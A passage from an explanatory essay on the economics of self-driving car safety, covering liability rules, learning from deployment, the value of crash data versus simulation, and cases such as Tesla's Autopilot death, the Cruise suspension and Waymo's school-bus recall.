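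In the top left case, every user chose the same firm from beginning to end in at least half of the simulations. In a theoretical version of the model, a firm that departs from the greedy strategy while its rival stays greedy loses every user from then on, provided that users always choose the firm they expect to serve them better.

As the table shows, the result reverses and exploration wins when both firms have had enough users to learn from before they compete, or when no option is very bad, because trying the wrong one then does little harm. The result also reverses when one firm has a head start. An exploring firm that has 200 users to itself before a greedy rival arrives keeps 88% of the later market, while a greedy firm with the same head start keeps only 70%. Exploration can also win if some users ignore reputation. When a tenth of users choose at random, the exploring firm's market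 share in the hardest case rises from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000.

Driving certainly has very bad options, so the model implies that an inexperienced newcomer should be wary of experimenting on its riders. Waymo has less reason for caution in a city where it has no driverless rival, because riders who dislike an experiment have fewer places to go and what it learns will help it against later entrants. Discounts could weaken that reason further. Aridor and colleagues leave prices out of the model but suggest that firms able to set them might compensate early users for exploration.

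The model fits jerky braking and bad drop-offs better than it fits deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that an average over 100 rides would almost never include one, and the person who dies may be a pedestrian who never chose the company. For deaths, news coverage has to replace the model's reputation score.

### Whether Tesla paid a similar price

Tesla's record is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. Joshua Brown died in Florida on 7 May 2016 while his Tesla was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. It was the first known death of its kind. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla's shares had "modest losses" when the news came out on 30 June, and that analysts dismissed the event as a "headline risk".

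A crash cannot hurt a company's reputation until people hear about it. Tesla said it had told NHTSA about the crash immediately, but the agency did not announce it for almost eight weeks. In the meantime, on 18 May, eleven days after the crash, Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, sold more than $2 billion of stock in a public offering (Loomis and Task, 2016).

Tesla's shares fell about 5% when NHTSA later opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which its cars had struck vehicles at emergency scenes. For a company of Tesla's size that is a lot of money, but Morningstar did not change its estimate of what Tesla was worth. Its analyst expected the investigation to end in a software update and more warnings to drivers. The deaths also did not stop Tesla from growing. It sold far more cars after 2016 than before, mainly because it introduced a cheaper model. Nobody can say how many more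 it would have sold without the crashes.

Tesla differed from Cruise and Uber in two ways that kept *R* small. Its customers sat behind the wheel and were supposed to supervise the car, so they could take the blame. Autopilot also did not depend on a driverless permit that California could suspend, so Tesla could go on selling cars and collecting recordings during the investigation. The threat of losing everything therefore applies mainly to driverless services, and much less to driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars.

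### What share prices show

An event study compares the change in a company's share price around a piece of news with the change expected from the wider market's movement. The method is poorly suited to self-driving crashes because the developers are often small parts of large companies. A Cruise accident was only one of many things affecting GM's shares, and the same is true of Waymo and its parent, Alphabet.

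The nearest substitute for direct evidence is a study of many kinds of AI failure. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures at listed companies and found that they lowered the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures reduced value more than older ones. This supports the view, but accuracy failures hurt share prices more than safety failures, which one wouldn't expect if investors mainly feared injuries and lawsuits.

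Evidence from car recalls suggests otherwise. In *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan examined 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 and found no statistically significant effect on share prices. Investors may regard recalls as routine. They have even less reason to sell if they expect the fix to be a free software update, as Morningstar's analyst did.

These studies can also understate the damage. News about one AI company can move its whole industry, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains. If the accident also lowers the benchmark, subtracting the benchmark's movement removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

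### When rivals pay as well

After the Tempe crash, the damage spread beyond Uber. In December 2017, the motoring organisation AAA had found that 63% of US drivers would be too afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle. By April 2018 the figure was 73%, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). A Tesla driver had also died in California that March, so Uber was not responsible for the whole change. Toyota and the start-up nuTonomy suspended their tests on American roads (Carrier Management, 2018).

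Harm to rivals makes an accident more costly overall but gives the firm that caused it no extra reason to be careful. In the care model, riders who leave one company go to another. If they give up on robotaxis instead, other companies lose business too. If each crash in the worked example also caused $1 million of such losses, society's stake would rise from $4.5 million to $5.5 million, while the firm's would stay at $3.5 million. Crashes would then be 57% above the best rate instead of 29%.

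Rivals try to limit the damage by setting themselves apart from the company that crashed. *Death by Uber* (Scali and Swenson, 2018) reports that within days of the Tempe crash, Waymo's chief executive told car dealers he was confident Waymo's technology would have avoided it. In 2023 California suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating. The more clearly the public and regulators can tell companies apart, the more of the loss falls on the one that crashed.

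*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared incident levels in the six months before and after 17 events, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions, and found no statistically significant changes. The comparison therefore gives no clear evidence that a notorious accident makes the whole industry more careful. But this is a weak test, because the incident data depends on news coverage. The Cruise suspension even looks like an increase in risk in that data, because reporters wrote so much about it.

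### Firms with little left to lose

A company cannot lose more than it has. If it will run out of money unless it reaches a milestone, a crash that destroys the company takes away what it was likely to lose anyway.

Suppose a start-up will be worth $200 million if it launches on time and nothing if it doesn't. If it works carefully, it has a 20% chance of launching on time and a 1% chance of a ruinous crash. If it hurries, it has a 40% chance of launching on time and a 10% chance of a ruinous crash. An established company faces the same choice, but it is already worth $10 billion and the launch would only add to that.

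| | Expected value if careful | Expected value if hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up near failure | $39.6m | $72m |
| Established company | $9,940m | $9,072m |

The start-up gains by hurrying and the established company loses almost $870 million, even if neither places any value on crash data. But if a buyer would still pay something for the start-up's recordings after it failed, the data would make the gamble slightly more attractive.

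Unlike the start-up, Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise had rich parent companies that could survive losing them, but this protected the parents more than the units. GM ended Cruise's robotaxi service, merged the unit's technical staff with its own, and planned to have them improve driver assistance in the cars it sells.

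## The view that firms deploy and learn too little

The first two views disagree about how much care a firm takes, but people who hold a third view worry more that it deploys too little. When a company puts a new technology into use, rivals learn from the results and customers can later buy safer versions. The company pays for the early mistakes but gets only part of the benefit. If the law also makes it pay for all the harm it does, it may deploy too late or not at all.

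### Use as an experiment

Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, developed this argument for technologies such as genetically modified crops and nanoparticles in cosmetics. They assume that tests before launch miss some risks, and cite as support a study of American medicines which found that more than half of approved drugs had serious side effects that the trials missed.

Their model has two periods. In the first, nobody knows whether the technology harms third parties, but everyone agrees that the chance is *p*. Potential users stand in order of how much they would gain, so that the user at position *u* gains *B − u*. Each chooses a level of care *x*. If the technology is harmful, a user does expected harm *h(x)*, which falls as care rises. Before anyone knows the truth, one user's care and expected harm therefore add up to

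*x + p·h(x)*

If enough people use the technology in the first period, everyone learns before the second whether it is harmful. Otherwise, nobody learns anything. In the second period, people can use a harmless technology freely and without taking care, but a harmful one does so much damage that nobody should use it.

Suppose *B* is 10, *p* is 0.5, the best level of care is 6, expected harm at that level is 5, and the threshold for learning is 4. Users are in thousands and money is in thousands of dollars per user, so totals are in millions of dollars.

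Under strict liability, nobody starts using the technology. Even the user who would benefit most would gain only $10,000, but would spend $6,000 on care and expect to pay $5,000 in damages. As a result, nobody learns whether the technology is harmless.

That lesson would have been valuable. If the technology is harmless, 10,000 people use it in the second period and gain $5,000 each on average, or $50 million in total. If it is harmful, they avoid it and gain nothing. The information is therefore worth

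*(1 − p)·½B² = 0.5 × $50 million = $25 million*

To learn the lesson, 4,000 people must use the technology in the first period. They gain $8,000 each on average, or $32 million in total, while their care and expected harm cost $44 million. Society therefore loses $12 million in the first period to get a lesson worth $25 million.

Society learns the lesson under a negligence rule that requires $6,000 of care. Users who meet that standard owe nothing for the harm they cause, so they compare their gain with the $6,000 alone, and exactly 4,000 of them gain at least that much. The extra activity is worth its cost because everyone learns from it, so Shavell's objection that negligence encourages too much activity does not apply here.

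In this example, the best level of care happens to attract the number of users that learning requires. If learning took 6,000 users instead, the lesson would cost $24 million at the best level of care and would still be worth having. But a court could attract that many users only by lowering the required care to $4,000. If harm falls by a constant proportion with each dollar of care, the extra harm would raise the cost to about $27 million, more than the lesson is worth. A court would also have to know roughly how much use learning requires, and nobody knows that for self-driving cars.

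Goeschl and Pfrommer find strict liability better when enough people would use the technology even if they had to pay for the harm. They also find it better in the second period, when there is nothing left to learn, so the lenient rule should be temporary. Their case for negligence gets stronger as the stakes rise. If every benefit and cost in the example doubled, the lesson would be worth four times as much, because twice as many people would use a harmless technology and each would gain twice as much. Learning it would still take only 4,000 users, and the cost would rise from $12 million to about $19 million.

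### Learning from use, not from accidents

The threshold in this model is a number of users rather than accidents, and widespread use without harm settles the question as well as harm does. Care does not affect how much anyone learns, so the best level of care is the same whether or not society wants the lesson. The model therefore gives society a reason to want more driving but not more crashes. In the terms of the care model, *V* and *W* are both zero because a crash adds no lesson of its own.

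The first and third views can therefore both be right about the same company. It may drive too few miles because others share the benefit of its driving, and take too little care on each mile because others bear part of the harm. If a government cut liability to encourage more driving, the company could take even less care.

How much worse the outcome is depends on whether courts can observe how much care someone took. Goeschl and Pfrommer assume they can, so to avoid liability a user must take the care the law requires. But much of the care a self-driving company could take is hidden from courts, so a negligence rule gives the company little reason to take it.

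In the model, there is also only one thing to learn, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Self-driving software keeps changing, and updates can introduce new errors. Waymo's August 2025 release led cars to pass stopped school buses, even though the fleet had already driven millions of miles. Such a product never fully reaches the model's second period. Goeschl and Pfrommer suggest extending their model to continuous monitoring, with strict liability taking over at some point, but they do not work out where that point would be.

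### When one firm owns the data

In *Learning by Negligence* the data is public, because victims, scientists and regulators can all see whether harm occurs. The paper contrasts this with Shavell's 1992 model, in which a firm can discover a risk by itself, for example by paying for more laboratory tests. In that model, strict liability gives the firm the right incentives both to learn and to take care.

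A robotaxi company falls between the two cases. Waymo publicly runs driverless taxis in several cities, so rivals and regulators can learn that the business is feasible. But Waymo keeps the recordings and labels that would help a rival build a safer car.

To see how ownership matters in the worked example, suppose a single firm runs the whole service and pays for all care and harm. To attract 4,000 users at one price in the first period, it must charge $6,000. Its revenue is then $24 million and its costs are $44 million, so it loses $20 million. Whether it starts the service depends on how much it can earn later if the technology proves harmless.

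| What the firm can earn from the lesson | First-period loss | Expected second-period profit | Does it start under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because rivals learn it too and compete the profit away | $20m | $0 | No |
| The profit from charging everyone one price | $20m | $12.5m | No |
| Everything each user gains, by charging each a different price | $12m | $25m | Yes |

Keeping the data private gives the firm more reason to deploy, but a firm that charges everyone the same price still doesn't, because its customers keep much of the benefit. The negligence rule would lead it to deploy, since it would then break even in the first period. If rivals learned the lesson too, even that rule would fail, because the firm would earn most by serving only 2,000 people at $8,000 each, which is too few for anyone to learn the truth.

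Owning data can also lead companies to deploy sooner than is best for society, since two companies may race to gather data that would win them each other's customers. The spillover argument is therefore strongest when rivals can learn from a company's experience, and it weakens or reverses when the company can keep the lessons to itself. Tong and Manea (2026) model the case in which companies pool what they learn.

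### Learning how to be careful

The standard model of accident law assumes that a firm knows how much each dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident. In *Learning-by-doing in torts*, Baumann and Friehe (2016) point out that people often have to learn this by taking precautions and seeing what happens. They use a two-period model to show that liability law may then fail to give efficient incentives, and they examine both strict liability and negligence.

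A robotaxi company that tries a new procedure for its remote assistants, for instance, learns whether the procedure prevents accidents. If rivals can copy the procedure, the company weighs the cost of the trial against only its own savings and may run too few trials. The spillover then reduces care as well as deployment.

The case for negligence is also weaker when a firm has to search for better precautions. *Strict Liability and Negligence with Search for Precautionary Measures* (Baumann and Friehe, 2021) models a situation in which everyone knows a basic way to prevent accidents, but nobody knows whether a better one exists. Strict liability can do better than negligence if the better method is moderately likely to exist and expensive to look for, which Baumann and Friehe think is typical of new and complex activities. Negligence does better if the search is cheap or its result is nearly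 certain in advance.

Self-driving cars fit both this description and the one in *Learning by Negligence*. A company learns some things only by driving, and others by paying engineers to look for them. A lenient rule helps the company learn by driving, but it may also lead the company to put less effort into having engineers look for problems.

### A model of the American car market

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) studies how liability affects when a company launches a product. In the model, a single company can develop a self-driving car and sell it alongside conventional ones. It chooses how much to invest, when to launch and what price to charge. Its investment builds up a "safety stock", which lowers the car's accident rate and shrinks if the company stops investing.

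Dawid and Muehlheusser's 2020 preprint calibrates the model with 7.4 accidents per 100 conventional cars a year and about $39,000 of damage per accident. The company pays a share *β* of the damage its self-driving cars do. When *β* is zero, it has the same liability as ordinary carmakers, so it can still face some claims.

A higher share makes the cars less safe for many years, though safer in the long run. A company that expects to pay more per car sells fewer of them and launches later, so it has less reason to invest early. For the first eight years, the safety stock is largest when the share, *β*, is zero. A company with a share of 29% takes about 20 years to overtake one with a share of zero. Above 29%, the company never develops the car.

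Under Dawid and Muehlheusser's measure of welfare, the best share is zero. The company still invests in safety even then, because customers bear much of the cost of accidents and will pay more for a safer car. This pressure would be weaker for robotaxis, because riders do not own the car and may know little about its accident rate.

Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on what it costs to make a self-driving car safer, so they picked values that gave a plausible launch date and ensured that there would be some level of liability the industry could not survive. The 29% is therefore not an estimate of that level for the real industry.

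They get a better result from a negligence rule under which the company pays for all damage until its cars reach a safety standard and for none afterwards. The company then hurries to reach the standard, because that ends all its liability at once. A minimum safety level that regulators require before launch works in much the same way.

With no extra liability, the company would launch cars that have about 62% more accidents than conventional ones. Under the best negligence standard, calculated with the preprint's formula, it would still launch them with about 15% more. In the model, the benefits to buyers and the earlier investment make up for the additional crashes. Someone who thinks a new car should never be more dangerous than the one it replaces would reject that trade, even if the total benefits outweighed the harm.

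In the model, safety improves only through spending, and the company learns nothing from driving. Strict liability slows safety improvements because it reduces the sales that would fund the investment. If the company also learned from driving, the case for an early launch would probably be stronger, although competition, which already gives companies a reason to hurry, could weaken it.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and as many said it had kept them from introducing new ones. They also cite two studies by Galasso and Luo. In one, suppliers innovated less after American states reduced liability in health care. In the other, companies that supplied makers of medical implants innovated much less because their liability had increased. Whether liability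 holds back self-driving cars therefore depends on how much of the harm their makers have to pay for under current law.

### RAND's case against waiting

The best-known numbers in favour of early deployment come from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2016 commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* raised the possibility of allowing driverless cars on the road before they were as safe as human drivers. More people would die at first, but fewer might die in total if developers used the early driving to improve the cars quickly.

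The following year Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tested a milder proposal in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over 15 years, the earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they examined. Over 30 years it saved more lives in all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reported.

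Their 500 scenarios included the two below, which come from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Launch when slightly safer | Launch when almost perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Almost perfect |
| Cars reach 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

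Most of the difference of 520,000 lives probably comes from putting safer cars in people's hands 20 years sooner, rather than from what firms learn from early deployment. In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. In the late scenario, they are almost perfect by 2040, after far less driving, so early deployment speeds up learning by about five years.

The rate of improvement is also an assumption. In Kalra and Groves's (2017) *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user supplies the pace at which the cars spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. It can estimate how many lives faster learning would save, but it cannot show that exposing more people to a car makes the car learn faster.

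When the report came out, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company he had co-founded, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report, which was peer reviewed.

The early scenario's forecast was wrong from the start, because nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Companies sold rides in small fleets instead, and even Waymo's 200 million miles are a tiny fraction of American driving. But people still make the argument. Schneier describes a newspaper essay in which a neurosurgeon compares self-driving cars with a drug that works so well in a trial that doctors stop the trial and give it to everyone. The neurosurgeon cites more than 39,000 American road deaths in a year. Schneier thought the essay read as if Waymo had paid for it.

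The comparison with a drug is incomplete because the conditions of the trial keep changing as a fleet expands. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on a freeway with lanes closed for construction, where Waymo's cars failed in May 2026. Still, if a fleet is safer than the drivers it replaces, every month of delay leads to deaths it would have prevented, and a company that considers only its own profit will not give those deaths their full weight.

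### Early crashes and the risk of a backlash

Critics of early deployment reply that a few deaths can turn the public against a technology and delay it for everybody. Kalra, a researcher at RAND, warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could "grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. According to Consumer Watchdog, her RAND colleague Groves told reporters that in a bad case "the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years".

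RAND's two scenarios give a rough estimate of how likely a backlash must be for waiting to save more lives than launching early. In the worst case, a backlash ends self-driving cars altogether and they save nobody by 2070. Without a backlash, an early launch saves 1.1 million lives, while waiting saves 580,000. Launching early therefore saves more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeds 47%. If the backlash were milder, the chance would have to be higher.

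This calculation overstates the case for an early launch in one respect, because the only alternative it includes is waiting for near perfection. Launching when the vehicles are 30% or 50% safer than human drivers might avoid most of the backlash and delay deployment by only a few years.

So far, crashes have mainly set back the companies responsible for them. Neither the Tempe crash nor the Cruise suspension stopped Waymo from expanding, although nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without them. A crash that killed several children might set back other companies too.

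### Bystanders who did not agree to take part

Some people object to comparing lives saved and lost at all, because the comparison treats bystanders as a source of lessons without asking them. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that a company testing on public roads is in effect running an experiment on everyone its cars meet. Riders can agree to the risk before getting in, but pedestrians can't, because no company could ask them all. Millar and Hepner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, draw on bioethics to argue that public tests need stronger informed consent, which would at least alert people that they are taking part.

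Residents of San Francisco made the same complaint to California's utilities commission. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes several, including one who wrote "We did not consent to this" and another who wrote that companies using the city as a laboratory had turned its people into "lab rats". Their letters show that some residents object to being used as well as to being endangered, though people who write to a regulator are not a representative sample.

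One reply is that medicine is unusual in requiring informed consent. *Experiments and Consent* (jefftk, 2019), a blog post answering a reader who had accused the industry of violating research ethics, notes that most fields neither require consent nor customarily ask for it. Online companies, for example, constantly test changes on their users. But these tests are a limited comparison, since they rarely put anyone's life at risk and people can stop using a website more easily than a street.

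Kalra's comparison with new human drivers is closer. Teenagers can become good drivers only on the road, so society lets them drive while they are still fairly bad at it, without asking pedestrians for consent. If that is acceptable, a self-driving car that is safer than a teenager should be too. But a teenager does not turn the experience into a commercial asset. A new driver's neighbours also usually have children who will need to learn, whereas the bystanders a robotaxi endangers may never ride in one.

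The objection is therefore strongest where the risks and benefits fall on different people, as they do under the negligence rule in the worked example. The first 4,000 users come out $8 million ahead and later users expect to gain $25 million, but bystanders bear $20 million of expected harm without compensation.

*Mutual Benefit* proposes that companies share their test data with the public, as an imperfect substitute for consent and a way to spread the benefits of testing as widely as its risks. It also cites American rules on testing emergency treatments on patients who cannot speak. The rules allow such research without assuming that everyone agrees to it. A city could similarly decide as a community whether to allow tests, but only if the companies told it enough to make the decision an informed one.

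Another answer is to keep strict liability and subsidise early use. In the worked example, a subsidy of $5,000 per user brings in the same 4,000 people as the negligence rule and produces the same lesson. Taxpayers pay the $20 million that would otherwise fall on bystanders, and anyone who is hurt can claim compensation. Users still pay for the harm they do, so they still have a reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe. But bystanders would still face a risk they had not agreed to, and compensation cannot help those who die.

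## What a crash teaches that near misses and simulation do not

No self-driving company seems to have published what a crash recording is worth to it. Anyone estimating *V*, the private value of crash data, has to start from what the company could have learned without the crash. Suppose a lesson is worth *L* to the company. Without the crash, the company would have learned the same thing with probability *q*, at an extra cost *k*, from near misses, simulation or staged tests. Then

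*V = L − q(L − k)*

*V* ranges from *k*, the cost of the substitute, when the company was certain to learn the lesson anyway (*q* = 1), to *L*, when it could have learned the lesson only from a crash (*q* = 0). With invented values of $2 million for *L* and $100,000 for *k*, *V* is $290,000 when *q* is 90% and just over $1 million when *q* is 50%. The $0.5 million in the earlier worked example corresponds to a *q* of about 79%. So most of the uncertainty about *V* comes from uncertainty about how well the substitutes work.

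### Making a crash out of something milder

When a test driver overrides the car, the recording doesn't show what the car would have done next. Engineers can find out by restarting the scene in simulation just before the takeover and letting the software continue. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports the results of this method for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, almost all of it with a test driver on board. Waymo could study 47 contacts between its cars and something else, though only 18 happened on the road. The other 29 happened only in simulation, because the driver had taken over. But the method needs a human at the wheel, so it can't be used for a driverless taxi. Engineers also have to guess how the other road users would have reacted.

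Engineers can also alter one near miss to produce many simulated crashes. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recorded scene that the driving model handles badly and rebuilds it as a three-dimensional environment. A second model then varies the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, for example by making another car cut in sharply. The driving model trains on these variations by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes instead of teaching it to copy a recorded drive.

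A rebuilt scene contains only what the sensors recorded, so the picture breaks down if the simulated car strays far from the original route. Waymo's newest simulator avoids this problem by generating the missing parts. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can simulate situations that no Waymo car has encountered. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo's published examples are scenic drives, but the conversion could presumably also work on a stranger's video of a crash. In its announcement, Waymo did not report how much these simulations have reduced real crashes.

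The many police records of human drivers' crashes are another substitute. In a 2021 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, then simulated them with Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Using these records doesn't hurt the company's reputation, but they contain only human mistakes, not software errors such as driving past a school bus because of a faulty prediction that the car is in the bus's way.

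Staged tests let engineers control everything, including physical contact, but someone has to think of the situation first, as with most generated scenes. A crash can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, but a near miss would often have revealed it too.

The exception is what a car does after it hits something. When the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the dragging depended on how the software interpreted the first impact. A near miss could not have tested that, because it involves no impact. A collision with a bollard might have, as might a staged test with a dummy, if Cruise had thought to run one. The extra value of a real crash is probably highest for failures of this kind, which are few.

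### How driving models improve with data

Waymo's research shows that a company can improve its models a great deal without using any crashes by its self-driving system. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models of different sizes to predict how road users, including the Waymo car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds. They used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers and deliberately left out every mile the software had driven.

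The models' error fell as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by roughly the same proportion. Results also improved in closed-loop simulation. Making the best use of ten times the compute would take a model about 4.3 times as large and roughly two and a half times as much data. Human drivers can provide that data. Baniodeh and colleagues also explored training on the recorded movements of other road users, which would let a company learn from every driver its cars pass.

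These results mostly describe average performance, and a crash is an unusual event. For the same amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a model has to see a lot of driving to learn the less common situations. They suggest collecting more data or choosing it better.

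Detectors trained on ordinary driving data can perform badly on rare objects. CODA, a public dataset from 2022, consists of 1,500 street scenes containing things that drivers seldom meet. Detectors trained on standard driving datasets reached a mean average recall of no more than 12.8% on it. Mean average recall is roughly the share of objects that a detector finds and places accurately. Sandhaus and colleagues cite this result in arguing for more sharing of safety-critical data. Those detectors are now several generations old. The CODA scenes also came from ordinary drives in which nothing had gone wrong, so the result shows that rare scenes are valuable, but not that a company needs crashes to get them.

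*World Engine* comes closest to measuring what substitutes for crash data can do. Li and colleagues found that adding ordinary driving data soon stopped improving performance on rare, dangerous scenes. When they further trained a model that had learned from 50,000 scenes, using altered versions of hard ones, it improved as much as it would have with about 14 times the ordinary data. The same method cut simulated collisions by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 scenarios in a production system that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving.

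Both results come from simulation, so they show that practising in one simulator helps a model in similar simulations. The team also drove a car about 200 kilometres around Shanghai without a disengagement, but American drivers have a reported crash only about once every 500,000 miles, so a drive that short shows almost nothing about crashes. A road comparison between two fleets, one trained with the altered scenes and one without, would make the results more convincing. Even so, the results suggest that a company can get much of the benefit of a crash from a recording of a near miss, which would make *q* high for any problem the company already knows about.

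Recordings may also become less useful as they age. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, trained language models on Reddit posts from different years and found that after about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. Roads change more slowly than the language people use online, but a recording of a failure is useful mainly for correcting the model that failed, and companies replace their models often. A stock of old crash recordings is therefore probably less useful than its size suggests.

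If *V* is small, so is its effect on care. In the earlier worked example, cutting the lesson's value to both the firm and society from $0.5 million to $0.1 million lowers the excess of crashes only from 29% to about 26%.

### What organisations learn from failure

Research on other industries seems at first to support a higher *V*. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, using the industry's record since the first satellites. They tested whether an organisation's past failures or its past successes better predicted success on later launches. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained those lessons longer. They also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

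This comparison is between failures and successes, but the care model needs one between failures and near misses, and in rocketry a near miss often counts as a success. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged part of a booster. The flight went well, and NASA kept launching. Three months later, foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's wing, and the crew of seven died on the way home. NASA then grounded the shuttles for more than two years and redesigned the tank.

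NASA already had much of the technical information from Atlantis, but it took the disaster to make the agency act on it. If self-driving companies behave the same way, they may improve faster after a crash even when the recording teaches their engineers nothing new. That is no reason for a manager to tolerate crashes, though, because a company that realises it has been neglecting near misses can assign people to study them for a tiny fraction of what an accident costs.

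The variety of accidents matters as well as their severity. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan examined accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that a varied record makes it harder to settle on a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, so the airline investigates further. It was mainly specialist airlines that benefited, while generalists learned more from other airlines' experience and from better technology. For a self-driving company, this is another reason to prefer many different minor failures to a few grave ones.

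Pressure from outside may lead to shallower learning. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee compared carmakers' voluntary recalls in the American market with recalls the government required, between 1966 and 1999. They measured learning by the number of involuntary recalls a company had later, which fell more after voluntary recalls. Part of the difference may be that better-run companies both recall cars early and make fewer mistakes.

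### School buses after the fix

Waymo's recall over school buses is a well-documented test of whether a self-driving company turns failures into fixes. The recall counts as voluntary, but Waymo was under pressure. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had a report of only one incident, but it thought there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

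On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, according to the company's recall report to NHTSA. The next day, NHTSA sent Waymo a formal demand for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. It also refused a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

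Waymo had plenty of examples to learn from. All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and in early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a staged test. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A parking-lot test of the driving software might also miss mistakes by remote assistants, such as the one that led to a violation in January.

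On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and puts "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

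The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose, for illustration, that NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 40 of them in those two months and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over nine months of school, the rate fell from 20 a month to fewer than seven, a drop of two thirds. If they all came before the end of March, the rate fell only to about 14 a month. The fleet's mileage probably grew as well, which would make the improvement per mile larger. Outsiders can tell that the fix was incomplete, but they would need the confidential total and the dates of the incidents to work out how incomplete it was.

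The count may also miss incidents. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the dozens of filmed violations are a small part of the total, because most places have no cameras on their school buses. He also points out that Waymo had twice promised the problem was fixed.

Waymo has had similar trouble with construction zones. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over cars entering them (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The second recall may have had a different technical cause, but the first had not made the cars reliable around closed lanes.

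These cases lower the likely value of *V*, since a recording is worth little to a company that can't turn it into a working fix. Waymo had many recordings of its cars passing school buses before any of them hit a child, and it still had trouble correcting the behaviour. A collision would have shown its engineers much the same scene, while doing enormous harm to the child and the company. We can't tell from these cases whether the problem was technically hard or Waymo put too little effort into it. Its refusal to stop driving during school hours fits either explanation, because it may have believed the software was ready.

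### Counting crashes to measure safety

Crashes matter more for measuring safety than for training. A company can train on near misses and simulated collisions, but it can directly measure how often its cars hurt people only by counting real injuries. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles of driving this evidence requires.

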